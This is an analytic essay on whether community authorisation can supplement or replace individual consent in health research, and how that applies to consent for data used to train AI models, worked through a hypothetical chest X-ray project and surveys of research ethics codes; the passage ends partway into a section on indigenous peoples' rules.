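# Community consent in global health research and what it teaches about governing data for AI

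## Individual consent, community authorisation and data for AI

In health research, community consent means that researchers seek the agreement of a group, or of a body that acts for it, before they study its members. In much of Africa, this means going to village councils, chiefs and family elders before speaking to any patients. The idea has recently spread to data for artificial intelligence, where asking each person separately works badly and is sometimes impossible.

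The term "community consent" is used for two different claims. The first is that a community's agreement can replace each person's own, so that once the council agrees, researchers may enrol its people or copy their records. The second is that researchers should need the community's agreement as well as each person's own, so that either can stop the work. Decades of clinical trials and genetic studies bear on both claims. The question is which claim they support, and how much of the answer also applies to data that developers use for AI.

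### What individual consent is meant to do

Individual consent is a person's own informed and voluntary agreement to take part in research or to have their data used. It permits acts that would otherwise wrong them, such as putting a needle in their arm. For consent to be valid, the person must be capable of deciding, have and understand the relevant information, and be free of coercion.

Consent also gives one layperson a veto over any number of experts, which needs justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven justifications: consent protects people's welfare, respects their autonomy, prevents abuses such as deceit and assault, maintains public trust in medicine, follows from people's ownership of their bodies, stops one person from holding arbitrary power over another, and preserves a sense of bodily integrity.

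Some of these arguments for individual consent weaken when research uses records rather than people's bodies. Owning my body does not obviously settle who may read my health records. The argument from protection is also weaker, because the main danger in studies of anonymised health records is a security breach, and few patients can judge whether a database is secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry instead recommends legal and technical safeguards, with democratic decisions about whatever risk remains. This gives collective decisions some support, but only a limited amount, since even a secure database can give its owner arbitrary power over the people in it.

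Review by a research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) is a second safeguard alongside consent. Before a study starts, the committee weighs the risks and checks how the researchers will ask for consent. It can also waive individual consent, which lets researchers use a person's data without asking them. For stored data, the 2016 *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans*, from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, allow a waiver only if the research would be impracticable without it, has important social value, and poses no more than minimal risk to participants or to the group they belong to. The committee grants the waiver as a reviewer and does not act for the community.

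### Why consent for stored samples became broad

Until biobanks (stores of samples and linked health data kept for research) became common, researchers asked for consent study by study. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) explains why that stopped working. Researchers may use a bank's samples in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, over years or decades, and donors give the samples before anyone has thought of most of those projects. Asking every donor again for each project costs money, tires donors, and skews the results when some never reply.

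Most biobanks therefore moved to broad consent, in which a donor agrees once to a range of future studies that have not yet been specified, usually with some oversight of later use. Often an access committee provides that oversight by deciding which researchers may use the stored data or samples. H3Africa, a large network of genomic projects in Africa, works this way.

Mikkelsen and colleagues defend the change on grounds beyond convenience. After the blood draw, the physical risk is close to nil. The remaining risks are leaks and research that offends the donor's values, and both depend more on how the managers run the bank than on any single study. A donor deciding whether to trust the bank is therefore considering roughly the right question.

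An obvious objection to broad consent is that nobody can be informed about studies that do not exist yet. One interviewee in *Ethical issues in the export, storage and reuse of human biological samples*, a 2014 study in Ghana and Kenya, called such consent "certainly not valid" for this reason. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* (Chokshi, Thera and colleagues, 2007), which drew on malaria research in Mali, considered limiting consent to a single disease. This offers limited protection, because a malaria project might well test for haemoglobin variants, and that test can also show that a child is not biologically related to a parent. The paper also discusses leaving enforcement to ethics committees and funders, or listing what researchers may never do with a sample. The 2016 guidelines accept broad consent only with proper governance, and they require fresh consent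 for any use outside the agreed range.

### A ladder of community roles

Communities are involved at several points, and the phrase "community consent" covers too many of them. The roles are easier to tell apart when ordered by how much power the community holds.

1. **Being informed.** Researchers explain the study at meetings or over the radio, as a team in Mali did before a malaria genetics study. The community learns what is coming and decides nothing.
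2. **Being consulted.** Researchers ask for views and may change the study in response. People in western Kenya widely approved of reviewing research proposals in the *baraza*, a traditional public assembly, according to *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives* (2012). The 2016 guidelines add that where the leaders are all men, researchers should seek out women's views as well.
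3. **Giving permission to enter.** Chiefs, elders or officials give researchers leave to approach people. This enrols no one.
4. **Holding a veto.** A body acting for the community can refuse, and the study then does not happen there. Chokshi and colleagues would give a veto to every social unit that researchers consult, so that one refusal is enough.
5. **Deciding in members' place.** The body's agreement enrols people or releases their data, and nobody asks the members themselves.

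Community engagement is any organised exchange between researchers and a community, from information meetings to shared decisions. Community authorisation is a narrower term for a decision by a body acting for a community to permit or refuse research or data use. It covers both a veto and deciding in members' place, and many writers call both "community consent". Some also use the phrase for permission to enter a community. *Engaging diverse communities participating in clinical trials* (2010), which draws on trials in several African countries, warns against this last use because it could imply that researchers need not ask individuals once the leaders have agreed. Leaders in those trials themselves explained that their permission did not replace individual consent.

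Informing a community, consulting it, seeking its permission to enter and giving it a veto all supplement individual consent. Only letting the community decide in its members' place would replace it. Under a veto, a villager who wants to join a trial cannot if the elders refuse, but nobody is put into a study against their will. Even where a community's refusal is final, its agreement only allows researchers to ask individuals for their consent. Chokshi and colleagues take the same view, that community consent may be a precondition but is "no substitute" for the individual's.

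A case between individual consent and community authorisation arises when someone prefers to let a village elder decide for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the question of which medical decisions a person may delegate as largely unexplored. The elder's authority in this case at least starts with the individual. An elder who decides for people who never delegated their decisions to him needs some other source of authority, and whether one exists is a separate dispute.

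In practice, it can be hard to tell whether community authorisation is supplementing individual consent or replacing it. A gatekeeper is a person or body whose permission researchers need to reach a group, whether or not the group chose them. *Balancing Ethics and Culture* (2024), a review of consent in African research, includes work that treats several layers of gatekeeping as protection against exploitation. But the same gatekeepers can also pressure people to consent. For that reason, the 2016 guidelines require researchers always to seek individual consent, however thorough the community engagement has been.

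### How data for AI strains individual consent

AI systems are often built on data from very large numbers of people, many of whom never dealt with the developer. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites without telling the people in them. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) discuss this case in *Can AI be Consentful?* Even a scrupulous developer would have trouble getting consent, because notices shown when data are collected cannot cover data gathered years ago. Individual consent is also a poor fit for data such as group chats, where one person's agreement exposes everyone else. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) raises both problems in arguing for collective consent assemblies.

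The future uses of data are also unknown when it is collected. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a patient who agrees to diabetes research and may not foresee that the data could help train an algorithm for an unrelated condition or a commercial product. Biobanks face the same difficulty, but they can put each new project before a committee. Once a developer has trained a general model, people can find new uses for it without going back to the data, so no committee receives a request. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who agrees to audiobook narration. The resulting model could produce political endorsements in the actor's voice.

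Algorithms can predict sensitive facts that a person never disclosed, but privacy law mostly regulates the collection of data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines this gap in a study of a large web-scraped dataset. The American retailer Target worked out from shopping habits which customers were pregnant, and in one case its advertisements reached a teenager's home before her father knew she was pregnant. Target used customers' own purchases, but genetic data can reveal facts about people who provided no data, since one person's sample contains information about a whole family, as *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) points out.

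Group harm is harm that falls on members of a group, including those who gave no data, because of what someone learned about the group. If enough people with an illness share their records, an insurer may be able to recognise the illness in people who refused, so refusing gives them very little protection. This seems the best reason to make some decisions about data collectively. It supports adding a collective veto to individual consent at least as well as it supports replacing individual consent.

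The last difficulty is withdrawing data after a model has been trained on it. The 2016 guidelines let a donor who leaves a databank have their data destroyed or returned, but deleting a record after training does not change the model, and removing one person's influence from it is hard.

### Consent to training and consent to deployment

Training is fitting a model to data, and deployment is using the finished model on people. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research*, a 2026 review, separates consent to training from consent to deployment. A patient who lets a clinic reuse X-rays for research has not agreed to let software help diagnose them, and may not know that it does. The people whose data trains a model may also hardly overlap with the people it is used on. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a system that learns from the records of poorer patients in public hospitals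 and then serves richer patients in private ones. Conversely, a community that withheld its data may still find the finished model in use at its clinic. A decision about training data, whether an individual or a community makes it, therefore does not settle questions about deployment.

Patients disagree about consent to the use of AI in their care. In the focus groups of *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), some heart patients saw no more need for consent than when a doctor uses any other computer system. Others would give one broad consent, and a few wanted the clinic to ask every time. Focus groups cannot show how common each view is among patients.

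In *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026) object that companies rely on terms of service that few patients read as permission to train models on therapy transcripts. Someone whose employer pays for the platform can either accept the terms or go without care. Larrauri and colleagues want a separate opt-in for training, clearly apart from consent to treatment, and would supplement this individual choice by including patient organisations on the boards that govern the data.

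### Zanzibar

*Operationalizing health data governance for AI innovation in low-resource government health systems* (Li, Wandella and colleagues, 2024) describes how this looks in an ordinary health service in Zanzibar, a semi-autonomous part of Tanzania. It is an insiders' account, as three of its four authors work for the Ministry of Health or for D-tree, a non-governmental organisation that has supported the ministry for over ten years.

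Patients there often face a request for treatment and a request for their data in the same conversation, and someone in pain focuses on the treatment. The easiest part to miss is secondary use, meaning use of data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for, and AI is among the most remote secondary uses. Sometimes data collectors do not ask at all. According to Li and colleagues, they assume that everyone would agree because the benefits are obvious, or that removing names makes asking unnecessary, or they fear that worried patients will leave the programme.

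D-tree tested these assumptions by surveying 97 people enrolled in the community health programme. It found that 44 percent did not know who could access their data and 32 percent did not know why the programme collected it. Nobody checked whether the others' understanding was correct, so the true figures may be higher. Yet only 1 percent had concerns about health staff and government seeing their data, 4 percent about de-identified data going to university researchers in the country, and 5 percent about it going to researchers abroad. Over 95 percent were open to hearing more about how others used their data.

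The survey is small and unpublished, and respondents may have been polite to an organisation that supports their care. Even if their answers were sincere, they were comfortable with a practice that many of them could not have described, which falls short of informed consent. The survey asked about sharing data with researchers, not about AI. Li and colleagues found no study of how people in low- and middle-income countries understand AI.

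Ministry staff decide which outside requests to grant. Most requests come from abroad, and the new guidelines provide for an agreement that holds researchers to an approved purpose. The ministry has also required some universities to help build its research capacity. This is a form of benefit sharing, an agreed return of money, services, credit or capacity to those who supplied the data. These arrangements fit data sovereignty, the claim of a people or state to govern data about its members under its own rules. But a state's approval is not the same as a community's, and in March 2024 an access committee with community members was still only a possibility.

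Li and colleagues suggest that collective consent might help where few people are used to digital data, "either instead of or in addition to individual consent". Adding collective consent would give Zanzibar's patients a say they now lack, but replacing individual consent with it would require a body entitled to speak for them. The only body making decisions at the time was the ministry, which also runs the health system that collects the data.

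## Whether a group can consent for its members

### The Human Genome Diversity Project's proposal

In 1991 the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and several colleagues called for a worldwide collection of human DNA, which became the Human Genome Diversity Project. Until then geneticists had studied mostly people of European descent. According to Cultural Survival, an organisation that campaigns for indigenous rights, they had almost entirely ignored the variation in about 85 percent of humanity. The organisers planned to ask 25 to 150 people in each of many populations for DNA.

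Indigenous organisations attacked the Human Genome Diversity Project's plan to collect DNA samples from 1993. The planners had described small indigenous peoples as "isolates of historic interest", and critics answered that these were communities with a right to decide how outsiders dealt with them. They also feared that companies would patent their genes. *"Bioethics in Action" and Human Population Genetics Research* (Brodwin, 2005) traces how the organisers responded. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, led a group that drafted the project's *Proposed Model Ethical Protocol for Collecting DNA Samples* (1997). Researchers would need consent from each person and also from the population, through its "culturally appropriate authorities". The project could refuse samples from anyone who broke the rules.

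Ross (2000), in *Ethical Issues in Population Genetics*, quotes the committee's reasoning. The project studied populations, not individuals, so its findings would be about populations, many of which had suffered discrimination or even genocide. Sampling a few willing members after their group had refused would be another attack on the group's autonomy. If the Navajo nation declined, the project would therefore turn away every Navajo volunteer. The committee acknowledged that some people would see this as violating the volunteer's rights, but it insisted on the rule anyway.

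Researchers would need consent at several levels, which Greely's group called a chain of consent. To study a Navajo village, they would need consent from the individuals, the village and the tribal council. They would need consent above the village level only if the villagers believed they belonged to the larger group and accepted someone's authority within it. The Navajo language belongs to the Na-Dene family, but nobody represents all Na-Dene speakers, so researchers would not need consent at that level.

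Greely's protocol gave communities a veto on top of individual consent. The Human Genome Diversity Project never officially adopted it and had shut down by the late 1990s. In the encyclopedia entry *Human Genome Diversity Project*, Jonathan Marks, an anthropologist who opposed the project, blames its failure to win US federal funding mainly on its reluctance and inability to deal with the social and political issues. According to Brodwin, the protocol satisfied so few critics because they wanted to help choose the research questions, but it offered them a decision only after scientists had chosen both the questions and the populations.

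Suppose a company wants to train a tuberculosis model on 40,000 chest X-rays from the hospitals of one district, one X-ray per patient. The elected district council votes to approve. The hospitals then write to the patients, and 12 percent of them, 4,800 people, object. Under Greely's protocol, the council's vote gives only the group's consent. The company would still need consent from each patient, and it could not treat the silence of the other 35,200 as agreement. If the council had refused, the company could not have used any of the X-rays, even those of patients who wanted to help.

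### Juengst's objection

The bioethicist Eric Juengst argues in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998) that group permission is confused in principle and useless in practice. He starts from the deme, the unit that population geneticists study. A deme is a set of people who are genetically more similar to one another than to outsiders, usually because their ancestors had children mostly with each other. Researchers cannot draw a deme's boundaries before sampling, because finding them is part of the research, so there is no one to ask in advance. A deme also lacks the moral standing to grant or refuse permission, since it is a pattern of genetic similarity and not a body of people who act together.

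Researchers could ask a tribe or an ethnic group as a stand-in for the deme. Such a group can make decisions, but Juengst argues that if geneticists sample along its boundaries and report results under its name, they make a social group look like a biological kind. That encourages discrimination, which the group's permission does nothing to prevent. He makes the same complaint in *Group identity and human diversity* (1998), where he rejects group rights in population genomics because they wrongly suggest that social groups have a genetic basis. He wants researchers to stop targeting social groups. Where they cannot, he thinks individuals should protect the groups they care about when deciding whether to take part, and scientists should tell them that this protection depends on them.

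*Evaluating Human Genetic Diversity* (1997), a US National Research Council committee's review of the Human Genome Diversity Project, describes a precedent for the danger. Between 1920 and 1950, scientists who studied blood types sorted people by the racial categories of the day, and many readers took the results as support for discriminatory policies.

Even if a tribe is the wrong unit for genetics, it has a stake in the research, because stigma follows the name of a social group. If a study reports that members of a certain tribe carry a gene for a dreaded illness, employers and neighbours will react to the tribe's name, whether or not the tribe and the deme have the same boundaries. Natri and colleagues (2024) add, in *Toward Justice and Community Empowerment in Genomics Studies on Sensitive Traits*, that such harm may come quickly while the benefits of the research remain distant or speculative.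 The anthropologist Morris Foster, whom Ross discusses, argues that a shared harm remains even if some members do not recognise it.

The worry that group consent hardens the boundaries between groups is stronger, but those boundaries harden mainly because researchers label results by group, which they can do without anyone's permission. Asking a group's permission adds to the problem because someone must first decide who belongs to it. The National Research Council's committee saw the fewest ethical concerns in samples that nobody could link to a person, place or population.

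The argument about demes does not apply to the X-ray example, because the company chose the district for its hospitals, not its ancestry, and everyone already knew the district's borders. The hardening argument does apply, because the council's vote would not stop the company from publishing tuberculosis rates by ethnic group or feeding ethnicity into the model. A contract that forbids both would do more for the district than a yes-or-no vote.

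The National Research Council's committee also rejected the veto. It called requiring both group and individual consent "too extreme", though it wanted researchers to consult the group and explain its objections to anyone who volunteered. Elsewhere in the chapter, it proposed that researchers who collect identifiable samples negotiate with the community, the family and the individual in turn. Each could decline or add conditions, but only within the limits the larger group had already agreed. This proposal comes close to the veto the committee rejected. Under its main recommendation, a council's refusal would not have kept a willing patient's X-ray out of the company's training data.

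### Which communities can decide

Both sides of this dispute spoke of groups in general. In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, Weijer and Emanuel (2000) instead sorted communities into types by the characteristics that matter for research. They then worked out which characteristics each possible protection depends on and matched protections to types. They recommend that researchers seek both consent and consultation from some communities, only consultation from others, and add no community protections for the rest. These protections are in addition to individual consent.

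Community consent requires a legitimate political authority that can decide in the community's name. A self-governing tribe with a council has one. People with diabetes may share clinics, a newsletter and a patients' association, but they have no government, so researchers can consult them but can't obtain their collective consent. People who use the same brand of phone have too little in common even to be consulted as a group.

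*What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* (2012) applies a similar rule to trials that assign whole villages, clinics or schools to a treatment at random. If a gatekeeper has no legitimate authority to speak for the group, researchers should not ask them for permission on its behalf or rely on such permission to go ahead, though they can still consult. This seems right, because a signature from someone without authority lets everyone involved believe that the community has decided, which is worse than having no signature.

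An elected district council has legitimate authority over roads and markets, but its authority over medical records is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on political authority sets out five accounts of legitimacy, and two of them give quite different results here. On the consent theory, an authority is legitimate only if its subjects have consented to it. A patient who voted in the last council election, or merely stayed in the district, has hardly agreed to let councillors release her X-rays. On the instrumentalist theory, an authority is legitimate to the extent that it makes people carry out duties they already have. The council could then release the X-rays only if patients already had a duty to give them to the company, or to medicine.

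A newly elected council might regret the previous council's approval and try to withdraw the whole district. The National Research Council's committee thought that withdrawal by a community might be impossible, in which case researchers should say so beforehand, both to the community's representatives and in each person's consent. The company would probably have to give this warning about withdrawal after its model has been trained.

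### What consultation adds

A group doesn't need a government to be consulted, so researchers can offer consultation to far more groups. In 2005 Neal Dickert and Jeremy Sugarman proposed that consultation should improve the community's protection, increase its benefits, make the research more legitimate, and share responsibility for carrying it out. *Evaluating community engagement in global health research* lists these four ethical goals alongside other proposals.

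Each goal would affect the X-ray project. Residents might point out a risk the company had missed, such as file names that include the patient's village in a place where landlords evict people with tuberculosis. They might ask for free use of the finished model in the district's clinics. This matters because, as *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (2007) observes, research in developing countries has a poor record of benefiting the communities that host it. The project gains legitimacy if people with a stake in it can speak while the company can still change its plans. If the council agrees to run a complaints office, it shares the work and some of the blame.

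None of these goals amounts to permission. Consultation would give the 4,800 objectors a hearing, but to use their X-rays the company would still need their individual consent or a waiver from a research ethics committee. Under the 2016 international guidelines, a committee can waive consent only if, among other things, the research would be impracticable without the waiver. The hospitals in this example have already written to every patient and counted the objections, so the company would struggle to argue that asking for consent was impracticable.

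Where a waiver is justified, *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (2024) recommends consulting the affected community by default. The paper concedes that some investigators will consult for show, making a waiver look acceptable when the community would reject it, but argues that a few bad actors are no reason to give up on consultation. That is true, but it does not prevent consultation for show. Dickert and Sugarman's goals do not help much either, because they do not determine how much opposition is too much. Twelve percent opposition could count as broad support or as a serious warning. The company could at least commit, before anyone answers, to stopping at a specific level of objection.

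### The communitarian defence

A community veto prevents willing members from taking part, so it appears to conflict with respect for autonomy. In *The value of communities and their consent* (2021), Pepijn Al argues that the two need not conflict. Al draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Will Kymlicka, who hold that people form their identities and learn to make their own choices through a community's practices. In some communities, one of those practices is to ask the leaders first. A consent procedure that addresses only individuals can bypass this practice and so weaken something that members' autonomy depends on. Researchers should therefore build the practice into the consent process. Al states that the community's consent does not replace the individual's.

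Buchanan, Sifunda and colleagues (2008), in *Assuring Adequate Protections in International Health Research*, go further in criticising individual consent. They cite the southern African idea of *ubuntu*, that a person is who they are because of other people. Where people think this way, they argue, the worry that relatives and elders exert undue influence rests on the questionable assumption that the individual's interests and the community's are bound to conflict. They add that individual consent often protects people poorly in any case. Many languages have no word for "research" or "placebo", and patients seldom understand consent forms properly and often do not grasp what random assignment means. They propose keeping individual consent and adding a layer of oversight by community advisory boards.

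The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on communitarianism separates claims about the social nature of the self from claims about the value of community. Neither kind of claim shows that a community's leaders may decide for a member. A woman may owe her language, her faith and many of her opinions to her village and still be the right person to decide about her own lungs. In *Communitarianism, Properly Understood*, Ya Lan Chang argues against politicians who use communitarian ideas to subordinate rights to the collective interest. Chang holds that communities partly constitute who people are, and that this is wholly compatible with individual rights.

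*Ubuntu* has a similar limit. The assumption that people in a district see their own interests and the community's as the same is false for at least the 4,800 who objected, even if it is true of their neighbours.

Al's defence also probably does not cover the district council. He defends practices that matter to people's identity and autonomy, such as visiting the village head before entering anyone's home. A committee vote on a data licence is not that kind of practice, and many residents could not name their councillor. His argument would support a veto for village elders if the villagers already brought comparable decisions to them and valued doing so, but surveys of who speaks for villages have had mixed results.

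### Why approval does not bind a dissenter

Greely's group, Weijer and Emanuel, Al, and Buchanan and colleagues all give communities some authority but keep individual consent. There is good reason to keep it, because consent releases someone from a duty, and only the person owed that duty can release them. A housing co-operative can let a film crew into the shared courtyard, but not into a member's flat.

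Communities have claims of their own. They can object to outsiders who use communal land, trade on the group's name, or publish findings about the group without telling it. If a district council approves a company's X-ray project, it waives the district's claims, and the company no longer wrongs the district by going ahead. But the council cannot waive a patient's claim over her own X-ray unless she has handed it that decision, as some people hand medical decisions to an elder, and she does not do so just by living in the district.

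The same reasoning supports asking the community as well. If a patient cannot waive the district's claims, the company would still have to settle them with the district after getting 35,200 individual agreements. The Navajo volunteer's case is less clear, because the nation can plausibly object to a study of "the Navajo", but it is harder to see how it has a claim over one man's blood. A study that used his sample without the label would respect both the nation's objection and his choice, provided nobody could work out the label from the DNA.

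A defender of replacement has a strong reply. Governments bind dissenters all the time, for example by taxing people who never individually consented. Buchanan and colleagues cite *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, the 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. They also cite ethicists who think people have a duty to take part in research, because everyone benefits from those who took part before, and refusers are free riders. Tuberculosis suits this argument well because it is infectious, so better diagnosis protects everyone. Copying an existing X-ray places almost no burden on the patient. The objectors will benefit from a model trained on their neighbours' records, and refusing hardly protects them, since the company can apply the finished model to them anyway. On the instrumentalist theory of authority, the council would be enforcing a duty that the patients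 already have.

The reply may well succeed in some cases, but it defends compulsion, not consent. If the council is compelling the 4,800, the company should not say they consented through their representatives. Compulsion also requires a law that gives the council this power, a public reason, a way to appeal, and evidence that the project needs everyone. Even if people have a duty to help research, it need not be a duty to help this company, just as most people who think they ought to give to charity would not let the council choose the charity and take the money.

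The need to include everyone is often the weakest point, and in this example it can be estimated. Without the objectors, the company has 35,200 of the 40,000 X-rays. Statistical error shrinks roughly as the square root of the sample size grows, so the margin of error for, say, the disease rate would be about 7 percent wider (the square root of 40,000/35,200 is about 1.07), which the company can accept.

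The calculation assumes that the objectors resemble everyone else. Suppose the district's patients include 4,000 miners, and 3,000 of them object because they fear for their jobs. Years of breathing dust scar miners' lungs, and the scars can look like tuberculosis on an X-ray. A model trained on X-rays from only 1,000 miners may misread those of the rest. This strengthens the case for compulsion, but also for finding out what the miners fear and offering them terms, such as a guarantee that no employer will see the data.

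Whether a group can consent for its members depends largely on whether a project can leave dissenters out. A company can delete 4,800 files before training an AI model, but a health service that treats a village's only water supply cannot exempt one household. For projects like the second, a collective decision may have to bind everyone.

### People who cannot easily object

In practice, some people who object will not say so. Ross would seek group consent only where a population's traditions leave such decisions to designated leaders, and would otherwise rely on individual consent with attention to local culture. This approach respects tradition, but those traditions may give women and young adults no voice.

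Under the 1993 international guidelines, which the National Research Council's committee relied on, researchers should not normally enrol women in societies that did not recognise women's right to decide for themselves. The committee accepted that it is wrong to keep women out of research that could benefit them, but held that freely given consent was just as important. Leaving women out of the X-ray project would probably also produce a model that works less well for them.

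The 1993 guidelines also allowed a trusted community leader to act as a go-between when researchers had trouble explaining a study, as long as everyone knew they could refuse. A nineteen-year-old man may find it hard to refuse if the go-between is the elder who will decide whether he gets land to farm. The leader's involvement then undermines the individual consent it was supposed to support.

Community approval can more easily replace individual consent when the data is already stored. In a clinical trial, a woman can still avoid taking part after a chief approves the study, by staying at home or making an excuse. But if her X-ray is already in a hospital's archive, a technician can copy it without meeting her once the community council approves. Unless somebody asks her separately, the council's approval replaces by default the consent it was meant to supplement. Asking her also takes care,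 because a letter about tuberculosis records could reveal to her husband that she had a test. It would be safer to let patients refuse in private at the clinic and to keep their names from the council.

People also belong to several groups at once. The National Research Council's committee describes the Nakanai of New Britain, an island in Papua New Guinea. Their name came from people who traded with them, and they now use it themselves. But they comprise several groups of villages with different languages and histories, and among themselves they identify by village and clan. It is not obvious who could consent for the Nakanai as a whole. Philip Reilly, a physician and lawyer whom Ross quotes, thought community approval could work in a tribe of a few hundred with clear leaders, but could not imagine it in larger groups.

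One solution is to give every relevant group a veto, as Chokshi and colleagues propose for each social unit that researchers consult. But if five groups each independently reject one project in ten, together they will block about 41 percent of projects (1 − 0.9⁵). If researchers instead seek consent from only one group, they will be tempted to choose the one most likely to agree.

Group consent is also harder when some members live abroad because, as the National Research Council's committee noted, they may think differently about research from those at home. The committee would let them volunteer once they had heard the objections, whereas Greely's group would have turned them away. In the X-ray example, some of the 40,000 patients will have left the district since their scan, and others were seasonal workers or refugees who could never vote there. The council does not represent any of these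 patients, but its vote covers their X-rays. The hospital has their last addresses and can try to ask them, though some may be impossible to trace.

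## What research ethics codes and laws allow

The main international codes of research ethics would not let a district council release its residents' X-rays on their behalf. They let other bodies, chiefly research ethics committees and national parliaments, set individual consent aside. Indigenous peoples' own rules give communities much more power, but mostly the power to refuse. Data protection law gives communities very little power.

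### The international codes

Codes of research ethics have force mainly because ethics committees, funders and journals apply them. The best known is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, first adopted in 1964. Under the October 2024 version, researchers may consult relatives or community representatives where appropriate, but may not enrol a person capable of consenting unless that person freely agrees. The 2013 version had the same rule but referred to community "leaders" instead of "representatives".

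The bigger change is that researchers should now engage with communities before, during and after a study, and enable them to take part in designing it. The WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024) lists this among the substantive changes. The change does not give communities a veto over the research.

The clearest rule on community consent is Article 6 of the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2005. In appropriate cases, it allows but does not require researchers to seek the additional agreement of a community's legal representatives. Neither that agreement nor a community leader's consent may substitute for an individual's own consent.

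UNESCO's 2003 International Declaration on Human Genetic Data defines consent as the agreement "of an individual", so a community's approval would not count as consent. The declaration recognises that genetic data can affect the whole group a person belongs to, but its remedy is for states to involve "society at large" in setting broad policy, not to ask the group about a particular study.

Under the 2016 *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans*, researchers should respect customs that require a leader or council of elders to permit their entry, but "in no case" may that permission replace individual consent. The guidelines are less definite about what happens when a community objects. Researchers and the community should agree beforehand who will have the final say, and the community may not insist on changes that would ruin the science. If they cannot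 agree, researchers may have to give up the study. If the community is severely split, the ethics committee should urge the researchers to go elsewhere. A determined community can probably stop a study under these rules, but they don't guarantee it. More specialised guidance includes Good Participatory Practice for HIV prevention trials and the Ottawa Statement for trials that randomise whole villages or clinics.

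The World Health Organization's *Guidance for human genome data collection, access, use and sharing* (2024) gives little support for a community veto. The heading of its opening principle refers to the rights of "individuals and communities to make decisions", but the text below affirms decision-making rights only for individuals with the capacity to decide. The relevant views of families and communities "should be taken into account".

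The WHO guidance is more useful on AI. It says people should be told, as specifically as possible, how others might use their data, including whether companies might use it and whether it might train AI. If the purpose isn't known yet, broad consent may be acceptable, but only with safeguards that include at least re-use rules informed by community engagement and oversight by a body such as an access committee. The broader the consent, the more safeguards WHO wants. The guidance covers only genome data, though WHO thinks it may be reasonable to apply the same principles to other health data, which would include X-rays.

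### Who can set individual consent aside

Under these codes, a community's consent cannot replace individual consent, but ethics committees can sometimes waive individual consent. For records from routine care, the 2016 guidelines also allow a lighter procedure, the informed opt-out, in which researchers may use a patient's records unless the patient explicitly objects. Patients must know about the procedure, have enough information, know they can withdraw their data, and have a genuine chance to object.

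In the X-ray example, the Human Genome Diversity Project's protocol would not let the company treat the silence of 35,200 patients as agreement. The 2016 guidelines would, if the project counts as health research and the letters arrived. A seasonal worker who moved away and never got the letter had no genuine chance to object, so the opt-out would not cover that X-ray. The company would also have to leave out the X-rays of the 4,800 people who objected, however the council had voted.

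Patients cannot opt out when a government requires clinicians to report every case of a disease to a registry, as many do for cancer. The guidelines defend this on the grounds that a registry with missing cases misleads in ways nobody can detect, and that everyone should share the burdens and benefits. The law compels this reporting, and the guidelines do not call it consent. Under the guidelines, researchers who later want to use the registry's data for something that is not clearly a public health activity need either individual consent or a waiver.

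The WMA's Declaration of Taipei, in the text adopted in 2016, covers identifiable data in health databases and biobanks. When a database serves "multiple and indefinite uses", consent is valid only if people have been told about, among other things, its purpose, the risks, who can get access, how it protects privacy, how it is governed and any commercial use. The declaration has no general opt-out for clinical records, so it would be stricter for the X-ray company than the 2016 guidelines.

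The Declaration of Taipei has two exceptions. In a serious and immediate threat to public health, where anonymous data would not be enough, an independent ethics committee can confirm that a waiver of consent is justified. A national law adopted democratically and with respect for human rights may also authorise "other procedures" to protect people's dignity, autonomy and privacy, as long as strict data protection rules apply. This wording seems to allow something other than consent, which is hard to reconcile with the previous lines of the same paragraph, under which no national rule should reduce the declaration's protections.

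A parliament could use the second exception, but a district council could not. This makes some sense because a parliament represents the patients who have moved to other districts. But it also gives the most remote collective body the most power over the individual's data. The community itself has a right to be consulted and to have its interests protected, especially in benefit sharing, and the rights of individuals prevail over other interests.

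Communities have a better chance of influencing how databases are governed. *Ethical guidelines for human research revised*, a report from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, quotes an article on the 2016 guidelines that calls broad consent "in essence" a "consent for governance". If good governance makes up for the control that donors lose, it matters a great deal who governs. For data from low-resource settings, the guidelines require that the place the data came from be represented in the databank's governance. A patients' group with a seat on the access committee could turn down a developer's request without claiming to consent for anyone.

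The Taipei rules may change, because in April 2025 the WMA appointed a group to revise them. It has since held expert meetings in Taipei, São Paulo, Vatican City and Oslo, and has listed a fifth. The WMA's *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026) lists AI, genomics and cross-border data sharing among the reasons for the revision. The Oslo meeting in September 2026 focused on the tension between consent, the common good and trust in public authorities, which also underlies the national-law exception. The 2016 text still applies until the revision is finished.

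### Indigenous peoples' own rules

Indigenous peoples claim authority over research because they govern themselves, which is a stronger ground than having an interest in the results. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, is not a treaty, but governments and courts often cite it. Several of its articles concern free, prior and informed consent, meaning agreement that a people gives without coercion, in advance and with the relevant information. Under Article 19, for example, states must consult a people through its own representative institutions to obtain this consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect it.

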